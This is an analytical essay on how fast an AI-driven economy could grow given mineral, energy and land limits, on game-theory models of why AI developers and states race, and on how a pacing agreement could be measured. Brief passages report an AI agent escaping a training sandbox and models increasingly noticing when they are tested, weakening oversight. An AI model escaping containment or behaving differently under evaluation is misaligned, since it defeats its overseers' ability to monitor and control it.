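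New refineries outside the leading country cost between 20 and more than 150 percent extra to build. The IEA attributes this to the lack of an industrial base, and finds that just one company outside China supplies the equipment for a key step in making high-performance magnets. Even with the equipment, engineers need a long time to adjust the process until the product is pure enough. The IEA estimates that diversifying the whole supply chain for magnet rare earths would cost about $60 billion over ten years, which would hardly matter to a region in the middle of an industrial explosion. Superhuman AI ought also to be good at designing equipment and tuning chemical processes. Refining bottlenecks therefore look easier to overcome than mining ones.

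Some shortages would be unexpected. In 2026, conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which half of the world's seaborne sulphur passes. Sulphur is used to make sulphuric acid, which producers use to process copper, lithium, nickel and rare earths. China then restricted its own exports of the acid, and for some minerals acid overtook energy as the largest production cost. An economy doubling every year would run into many shortages like this one, and each would take time to fix even if none was serious in the long run.

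### Where the deposits and refineries are

Neither of the two leading AI countries produces all the raw materials it needs. China refined about 14 million tons of copper in 2025 but mined only 1.8 million, so most of its supply began as foreign ore or as scrap. BOFIT cites an IEA estimate that Chinese companies invested roughly $120 billion in foreign mines between 2023 and 2025. The United States has more ore relative to its needs but still depends on imports for 57 percent of the copper it uses, about two-thirds of its rare earth compounds and metals, and all of its gallium. Chile, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, none of which is a leading AI developer, together mine nearly half of the world's copper.

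A country's share of production can exaggerate how hard it would be to replace. China's 99 percent of gallium is the highest share in the table, but the quantities are tiny. Schnebele puts American consumption at 19 tons a year. Plants in Germany, South Korea and a few other countries currently make none, but together they could probably still make about 100 tons a year. Gallium is also not scarce in the ground. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per ton, so 18 million tons of bauxite, a small fraction of what miners dig up each year, contain as much gallium as was produced in 2025.

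Producers recover gallium only as a by-product of processing bauxite or zinc ore, so a higher price does little to increase supply until refineries install the extra equipment. China's export controls have pushed the price in Europe to about five times the Chinese level, but a supplier's control over such a metal might last only as long as it takes to restart or build a few plants.

Copper is different because it is a bulk metal and has to be mined where the ore is. Rare earths are in between. China has about half of known reserves, but Brazil has 21 million tons and Australia 6.3 million, so the rest of the world is mainly short of refineries and magnet factories.

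### Why substitution matters so much

How much a shortage hurts depends on whether something else will do the job. The weak-links formula that Jones and Tonetti apply to tasks works for materials too. Let K be capital, including robots and the computers that run AI, and let R be raw materials:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)R^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

All the quantities start at 1, 1 − a is the share of materials in total costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so K^r shrinks towards zero as capital grows. If capital grows without limit and materials stay fixed at 1, only the second term is left, and output can never exceed

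(1 − a)^(1/r) = (1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Suppose materials account for 5 percent of costs. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output is capped at 1/0.05, or 20, times its starting level. If σ is 0.25, r is −3 and the cap is the cube root of 20, about 2.7 times. If σ is 0.8, the cap is 160,000 times, which is no limit in practice. If σ is 1 or more, there is no cap.

A cap of 20 would let output double a little over four times, and a cap of 2.7 fewer than one and a half times. Growth would slow well before output reached the cap. With σ at 0.5, nineteen times as much capital produces only ten times the output, and the share of income spent on materials rises from 5 percent to half. Rich countries today spend only a small part of their income on raw materials, which suggests that they are far from such a cap.

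The 5 percent share is only an illustration, and it is too high for a single metal. At 2025 prices, the copper mined in a year is worth about 0.2 percent of world output. With that share, the cap becomes 500 if σ is 0.5 and about 8 if σ is 0.25. A small cost share allows a lot of growth as long as some substitution is possible. If σ is zero, an economy with a fixed supply of the material could not grow at all, however small the share.

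Fixed supplies are also an extreme assumption. If mines expand, the cap on output rises in proportion, so in the long run output can grow as fast as the supply of the scarce material, but no faster. If σ is below 1 and copper production doubles every five years, the economy would eventually double every five years too, however many robots it had, unless engineers kept finding ways to use less copper.

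Nobody knows what σ would be in a robot economy, and it depends on how much time there is to adapt. A factory with a finished motor design and no copper has to stop, so over a month σ is close to zero. Over ten years, designers can find many substitutes. Flanagan lists aluminium as a replacement for copper in power cables and radiators, optical fibre in telecommunications, and plastic in water pipes. Johnston is less encouraging about rare earths, for which substitutes exist but generally work less well, and Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium compounds in many defence chips. An economy that doubled every year would face something close to short-run elasticities, unless AI engineers could redesign products as fast as shortages appeared. They might well manage the designs, but rebuilding the factories to match would take longer.

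Recycling would help a rapidly growing economy only a little. The IEA expects recycling rates for the main energy minerals to rise from about 10 percent today to nearly 20 percent by 2040, but scrap comes from things built years earlier, when a rapidly growing economy was much smaller. If robots last ten years and their number doubles every year, about a thousand are built for each one that wears out, so even perfect recycling would supply only about 0.1 percent of the metal for new ones. A region could also strip copper from old buildings and cars, which hold a good part of the copper mined in the last century, but only once.

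Davidson and Hadshar guess that materials won't be a bottleneck, though they call this an important area for further research. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth because people have used less of whatever was scarce, replaced it or become better at mining it. They see no reason for this to stop working just when robots overtake human workers. They also argue that the human body, which is mostly carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, shows that a capable physical worker needs hardly any rare materials.

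A robot economy would also have far more miners. Still, the historical argument is weaker than it seems. World output has grown by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 over the last ten thousand years. Given that record, it would be surprising if a shortage stopped the next tenfold increase, but much less surprising if one appeared somewhere in the next thousandfold. An economy that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years. For most of those ten thousand years, the limited supply of good farmland also slowed growth a lot without stopping it. And people usually had decades to find and adopt substitutes for scarce resources. The argument from the human body is sound about what is physically possible, but nobody knows how to manufacture anything like a body, so it has little bearing on the first few doublings.

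### A doubling fleet of robots

In *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*, Alden points out that forecasts of humanoid robot production range from 700,000 a year by 2035 to 10 billion robots by 2040. If a fleet starts at one million robots, more than ten times the number ever built by early 2025, and doubles every year, factories add one million in the first year, two million in the second and four million in the third.

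CRU's *The next commodity battleground* estimates that each humanoid contains 4 to 8 kilograms of copper. At 6 kilograms each, all the copper mined in 2025 would be enough for 3.8 billion robots. Yearly robot production passes that number in year 13, when the factories add 4.1 billion.

Magnets run out much earlier. A humanoid needs 3.5 to 4 kilograms of rare earth magnets, according to industry estimates that Argus Media reports. Adamas Intelligence calculates that 10 billion humanoids would take 186 times the world's current annual output of neodymium-iron-boron magnets, the strongest type. One year's output is therefore enough for about 54 million robots, and the fleet needs more than that in year 7. Those 10 billion robots would also take 14 times the current annual output of lithium. One year's lithium is enough for about 710 million robots, and the factories pass that number in year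 11.

Because the fleet grows exponentially, these dates don't depend much on the amount of metal in each robot. With ten times as much copper per robot, the shortage would begin in year 10 instead of year 13. The dates depend more on the doubling time. If the fleet doubled every two years, magnet demand would not pass current output until year 16, which would leave much more time to build refineries.

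The example leaves out the infrastructure the robots need. A robot that drew 500 watts day and night would need about 2.5 kilowatts of solar panels, because panels produce on average about a fifth of their rated power. At 5.5 tons of copper per megawatt, or 5.5 kilograms per kilowatt, that much solar capacity would contain about 14 kilograms of copper, more than twice as much as the robot. Factories, transformers and data centres would add more.

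Robot makers could easily afford more expensive copper. The six kilograms in a humanoid robot cost about $60 in 2025, and the robot sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so even a tenfold price increase would bring the copper to only $600. Builders, who use 42 percent of American copper, would be affected much more and would switch to plastic pipes and aluminium wiring. The first few doublings of the robot fleet could therefore use copper that other industries gave up, long before any new mine opened.

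Engineers could also replace the rare-earth magnets. Adamas Intelligence mentions iron-nitride magnets, which contain no rare earths, and induction motors, which need no permanent magnets. These alternatives would increase demand for other materials, including copper, but in this example the switch would still help because copper lasts six years longer.

### Energy, heat and land

Electricity would slow growth early on, which is why Binder expects the first doubling of generation to take about four years. The ultimate limits on energy are much further away. The Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, roughly 10,000 times what humanity uses. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 percent of it could run 10^14 robots, if each robot used 100 watts, as a human body does. They expect energy to limit the number of robots before materials do.

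With anything like today's robots, copper would limit growth before energy did. At 6 kilograms of copper each, 10^14 robots would contain 600 billion tons, 120 times the USGS estimate of identified and undiscovered resources. The 5 billion tons in that estimate would be enough for about 830 billion robots, or a hundred for every person alive. A fleet of one million would have to double nearly 20 times to reach that number, so the copper limit would hardly affect the first decade. Energy could be the tighter limit only if robots came to contain almost no copper.

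Waste heat would also limit growth, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. If the world used 100 times as much energy as today and got it from nuclear fission or fusion, the extra heat would come to about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach that level in just under seven years.

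Solar power mostly avoids this, since the panels use sunlight that would largely have warmed the ground anyway, but it needs land. Good panels yield something like 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying all of today's electricity would take about 0.06 percent of the world's land area, and the thousandfold expansion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would take about 60 percent. Long before that point, solar farms would compete with fields, forests and towns for space. Panels could go on the oceans or into orbit, though both are harder. A single region would run out of land sooner than the whole world would, unless it took over land elsewhere.

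### What this means for a region that pulls ahead

A single region has more room to grow than the world as a whole, because it can buy materials that others were using. The United States consumed about 2.2 million tons of copper in 2025, out of 29 million tons refined worldwide. If it could outbid everyone else for the entire supply, its consumption could double more than three times without new mines. China refines nearly half the world's copper, and if it uses about as much as it refines, its consumption could double only once.

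On the hopeful reading, this makes a fast-growing region depend on other countries for ore from Chile and the Congo and perhaps magnets from China. Each seller could ask for a share of the gains or refuse to supply a region that ignored everyone else's limits. Shortages would also give other regions more time. In the earlier example, a region with 25 percent of world output doubled its output every year and had 90 percent of the total after five years. If shortages stretched the doubling time to four years, it would have 41 percent after the same period.

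On a pessimistic reading of the same numbers, the region might not need foreign mines until its armed forces were far stronger than those of the countries that owned them. It overtook the rest of the world combined after about 20 months, before completing two doublings. A country with America's copper consumption could get that far on existing supplies if sellers kept selling. It could also stockpile materials in advance. The IEA estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could together stockpile 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year. A year of American copper consumption would cost about $23 billion at 2025 prices. Such stockpiles would not last long in an economy that kept doubling, but they might last long enough to build refineries.

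For the first two or three doublings, the pessimistic view that raw materials would do little to slow growth looks more convincing, at least for the United States. The materials exist, their prices hardly matter to robot makers, and other users can give them up. After that, the region would need new mines on a scale no country has attempted, and each doubling seems more likely to take several years than one. Raw materials would probably not stop a region from pulling ahead, but they would make it hard to grow to ten times the size of everyone else within five years using only its own deposits. Raw materials would do even less to slow recursive self-improvement.

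Whether shortages would lead to trade or conquest depends partly on whether the owners of the raw materials are willing to sell. Such a region could easily afford copper at many times today's price, and a war could wreck the mines, ports and power lines that made the deposits worth having. Seizing the deposits would make more sense if the owners refused to sell, or if the region feared that a rival would take them first. An embargo could therefore slow the region down but also give it a reason to attack.

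## Why developers and states race when most would rather slow down

Even if raw materials run short, a fast-growing region might still get two or three doublings, which could be enough to overtake everyone else. Other regions therefore have good reason to fear falling behind, as do companies, which would lose customers. Yet several people near the front of the race say they want it to slow. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Three days earlier, OpenAI had released a powerful new model, GPT-6 Astra (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Hypocrisy may explain some of this, but people can sincerely want a slower race and still keep competing.

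### A race between two players

Suppose two countries each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. A country that expects its rival to slow down does better by racing (4 against 3), and so does a country that expects its rival to race (1 against 0). So both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

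Now let any race, whether one country runs or both do, carry a probability p of a disaster that costs each country L. One country's payoffs become:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 − pL |
| Race | 4 − pL | 1 − pL |

Once pL is greater than 1, a country does best to slow down if its rival slows down. If its rival races, it still does best to race, because the expected loss pL is the same whichever it chooses. In this situation, called a trust dilemma, neither country is tempted to cheat any more, but each will race if it doubts the other.

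The doubt does not have to be small for restraint to make sense. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, it does better by slowing down whenever

q × pL > 1

With a 10 percent chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 20, the expected loss, pL, is 2, and slowing down is a country's better choice only if it is more than 50 percent sure its rival will too. If the loss is 100, it only has to be more than 10 percent sure.

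The right-hand column changes if the risk is higher with two racers (p₂) than with one (p₁). A country then does better to slow down, even if its rival races, when (p₂ − p₁)L is greater than 1. With L at 20 and p₁ at 10 percent, a second country does better to stay out if joining the race would raise the risk above 15 percent. If each project had an independent 10 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of two did would be 19 percent, so the second country would do better to stay out. If one racer is fairly safe and two are not, say with risks of 4 and 10 percent, each country wants to race only if the other doesn't, so each tries to make the other give way, as in the game of chicken.

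### Why close rivals cut corners

A second team can add to the danger just by making the first one hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

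If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Safety falls as enmity and the number of teams rise. It increases with μ, because when skill matters more, cutting corners gains less.

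Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

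In every row, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.1, its safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. A team that knew only its own capability would cut safety that far only if that capability was low. Public information is therefore generally more dangerous than private information, but the third row is an exception. With low enmity and a small μ, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

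This model doesn't show that AI companies should hide their progress, because each team chooses only once. It can learn that a rival is close but can't respond if the rival speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms watch each other and change speed at any time, and finds that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its best systems for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Information about rivals seems dangerous when they have no understanding with each other, but useful when they do.

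### Whether a shared danger can stop a race

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and that the usual case for an American crash programme is self-defeating. That case assumes superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. It also assumes governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

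If both assumptions are true, a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret, and if spies got in, the rival could copy the work and shrink the lead. A system able to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of, and its abilities would probably have to grow very fast to give such an advantage, leaving little time to develop controls. Even if the technical side went perfectly, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy that an American victory was meant to protect.

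In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. A country should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so they think checks on compliance could work even if they were far from perfect. But much of this conclusion depends on the assumption that racing alone gives a country only a fifth of what joint restraint does. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States would race because it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control.

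*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a catastrophe would have to be for countries to pause rather than race, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of one. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, where each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does, because a cautious country might still win and a safe winner ends the danger. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

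When the gap between the countries is wide, the leader can pause, but the country behind can win only by cutting corners. In one example from the same formulas, with C at 2, the leader pauses and its rival races, regardless of what the other does. So the willingness of American companies to slow down may be weak evidence that their Chinese competitors would too.

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the best case against the trust-dilemma view. If a rival is already racing, a disaster harms a country equally whether or not it races too. The size of the disaster therefore cancels out of its decision, as pL does in the right-hand column above, and only the gap between winning and coming second matters. Tan finds that a worse disaster widens what he calls the "suicide region", in which rational players deploy a system even though they expect to end up worse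 off. Smaller accidents would not stop them either, because the prize would be as large as before.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of the research organisation RAND, found in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan reaches a different result and attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race begins, while Tan starts with the race under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given.

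In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. At low risk, the firms race. At moderate risk, either racing or restraint can last, and at high risk, only restraint does. If one firm stops alone, its rival is left in the lead, but a disaster would ruin the rival too, so it also has a reason to stop.

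If firms care only about money, though, the risk of disaster has to be large before racing is worse for them than slowing down. Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year when both firms race and by 10 percent when both slow to the pace of safety research. Racing is then worse for both only if it carries a disaster risk above 10 percent a year, the difference between the two growth rates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Spread evenly, a 10 percent chance is about 1 percent a year. A firm that put the risk at 1 percent a year and counted only its own profits would keep racing.

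Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that a race can be self-defeating, but as Tan points out, knowing this may not stop one that has already started. Another weakness in their argument has grown since they wrote it. They picture superintelligence as a separate state project that would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and they accept that limits on AI in general would probably fail because its military and civilian uses look so alike. In 2026 commercial developers are automating their own research with the same kinds of models they sell, so a government could end up in this race without having decided to enter it.

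### What keeps the race going

Disagreement about the risk is probably the hardest obstacle to remove. Suppose two countries both put the loss from a disaster at 20. If one thinks the probability is 10 percent, its expected loss, pL, is 2, and it would slow down for a rival it trusted. If the other thinks the probability is 1 percent, its pL is 0.2 and it races whatever its rival does, so the more worried country races too. Experts also disagree about the risk. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which, depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

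Rivals also don't know exactly who is ahead. In September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Competitors had to guess how long the model had existed and what else it could do. A government that overestimates a rival's hidden progress may race to catch up when it isn't behind.

Armed forces have reasons to want better AI long before it reaches superintelligence. In a controlled test, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A government can use the same skill to find holes in its own country's software before an enemy does, so giving it up would weaken the country's defences as well as its attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model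 is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers found open-source AI agents used in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

Investors want growth, and a company that paused would still have to pay for its data centres while competitors caught up and undercut it. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter is doubling every nine months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Financial interests also make calls for restraint harder to believe. Critics suspect that a government-backed slowdown would mainly protect the leading companies, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points out that technology companies have often said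 one thing in public while paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite.

A slower pace also has drawbacks for everyone else, including later cures. In the two-country game, suppose each country loses d through delay when both slow down, so that each gets 3 − d. If one country slows down, the other's best reply is to slow down too only if pL is greater than 1 + d. If d is more than 2 + pL, both countries prefer racing to slowing down together, so there is no dilemma.

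A crude calculation gives a sense of how large d might be. About 60 million people die each year. If superhuman AI ended all death on the day it arrived, which is far more than anyone should expect, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or about 0.75 percent of the people alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Under more realistic assumptions about medical progress, the required reduction would be much smaller. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that a year of extra work would not reduce it, can still reasonably object to waiting.

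### How long one side could slow down alone

A leader can slow down without anyone's agreement until its rival catches up. If the leader is G months ahead and slows to a fraction v of its old speed, a rival that continues at that old speed catches up after G/(1 − v) months. A three-month lead therefore allows a complete stop for three months or half speed for six.

Most public estimates of the American lead over China compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4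 November, and the measured gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the gap was 52 days.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity only, and puts the gap at six to seven months. The best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The estimate also predates the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's files.

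Estimates of how far Chinese developers trail differ mostly because they measure different capabilities. On general capability, Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026, close to Raschka's figure. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten. Chinese developers therefore seem to be further behind in cybersecurity, where a lead matters most to armed forces.

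Benchmarks may also overstate how close the followers are. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put Moonshot's previous model at least four months behind and probably six, partly because it seemed better at tests than at practical work. However, Willison reports that a different general index placed Kimi K3.1 Pro behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out the month before. These estimates all exclude the private models that companies use in their own research, which matter most for recursive self-improvement.

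Each month of lead also gives a larger advantage than it used to. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month lead means models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long. When the doubling time was seven months, the same advantage required a six-month lead.

The catch-up formula assumes that the follower would keep its speed if the leader slowed down, and that may be wrong. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot trained its earlier model partly on the output of American ones, a practice known as distillation. A developer that learns this way would slow down too if it had nothing newer to copy. But Moonshot still improved its model after American companies tightened their defences against copying. The United States has a clearer advantage in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues find that it has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and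 China about 10 percent. Even so, a lead of three to six months would allow time for more careful testing before a release, but not for years of safety research.

### Whether slowing down would help adversaries

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had argued in 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This argument has considerable merit. With a lead of a few months, the United States would probably fall behind China if it paused for a year. If Moonshot or Z.ai then published its model's weights, nobody could take them back. The United States would also have less to offer in any later negotiation, and Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that countries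 are more tempted to cut corners once they have fallen behind.

But this is an argument against slowing down alone, and most current proposals, including those American AI companies made in 2026, call for slowing down together. In terms of the two-country game, Bessent was claiming that q, the chance that China would slow down if America did, is close to zero. He may be right, though saying so in public gives Beijing more reason to expect a race. His claim that nothing else would matter also assumes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and Katzke and Futerman expect a race to be most dangerous in that case. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that winning would bring such an advantage. If it is right, coming second would be less disastrous and slowing down less risky.

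Chinese leaders have spoken in favour of restraint. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence. That July, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation. Neither man offered to hold back Chinese models, and a country that is behind benefits when the leading country slows down. Chinese strategists also have a security concern. According to Katzke and Futerman, they emphasise that each nuclear power should remain vulnerable to the other, a balance that an American superintelligence could end.

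American calls for a slowdown can look just as self-serving from China. The columnist She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, mocks the leading American companies for making a show of wanting to slow AI down while releasing one flagship model after another. One columnist doesn't speak for Beijing, but the complaint is fair, and it mirrors Bessent's view of China.

Chinese companies' behavior is mixed. In August 2026 Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, much as American developers have done with their models. By October its weights were public, and it was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

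## What an agreement could limit, and how it would be measured

Even governments that trusted each other completely would have to agree on what each was promising not to do. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. This definition states the aim but doesn't specify anything an inspector could measure. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. An agreement could limit how much computing power developers use to train a model, how capable the model is, how quickly AI improves AI, or what people do with the model afterwards.

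### Training compute

For a standard language model, the number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

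6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

or 60 percent of the 10^25 at which European law presumes systemic risk.

A cap at 10^25 would rule out a model with twice the parameters and twice the data, which would need 2.4 × 10^25. Developers can calculate C before they start, but they can test a model's capabilities only once it exists. Large runs also need a lot of hardware. Performing 10^25 operations in three months would take about 3,200 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40 percent of their top speed. Compute thresholds therefore appear in many proposals, including a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop superintelligence.

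A fixed cap on computing becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If better algorithms triple what developers can do with the same computing every year, developers could do 27 times as much under the cap after three years, and a model that once took 3,200 chips would take about 120. Governments could compensate by lowering the cap by two-thirds every year, but they would soon have to police university departments and medium-sized companies.

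A threefold yearly gain is somewhat above older estimates. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu cited estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. That is a gain of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year, so after three years the computing allowed under a fixed cap would achieve as much as 5 to 16 times that amount would have at the start. Epoch AI estimates such gains from the trend in capabilities and data on how much computing each model used, separating the effect of more computing from that of better software.

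Methods have probably been improving faster since 2023. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress had doubled in speed. By Cotra's reasoning, a company with that speedup would be improving its methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If methods used to improve threefold a year, a 27-fold erosion that once took three years would now take 12 to 14 months.

Developers can also raise capability in ways that 6ND leaves out. The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the reinforcement learning that follows, which can also use a great deal of compute. A cap on total training compute would include reinforcement learning, but it would miss the extra compute that a finished model uses when it works on a question for longer. It also would not stop developers from distilling a large model trained before the cap took effect.

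### Capability relative to people

A limit on capability would avoid most of these problems, because it applies to what a system can do, however the developer built it. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed one in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limit could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

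Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies will fall behind unless their competitors follow the same rules. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed test environment, and they say that stopping put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

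Capability relative to people is also hard to measure above human level, where it matters. METR can compare models with people because people can still do the tasks. Once a model beats every expert, there are no higher human scores to compare it with, so a second, higher threshold needs another scale.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that intelligence comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a huge body of data, and that most AI techniques merely harness it. If so, measuring prediction is the closest anyone can get to measuring intelligence.

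Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a test set, taking the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averaging them gives the loss, L:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

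perplexity = e^L

A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.7. A perplexity of 7.4 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to the Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to resolve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, which looks small for such a large change in ability.

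*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's main methods of checking models to work less well in that range, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. He therefore proposes a first limit that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

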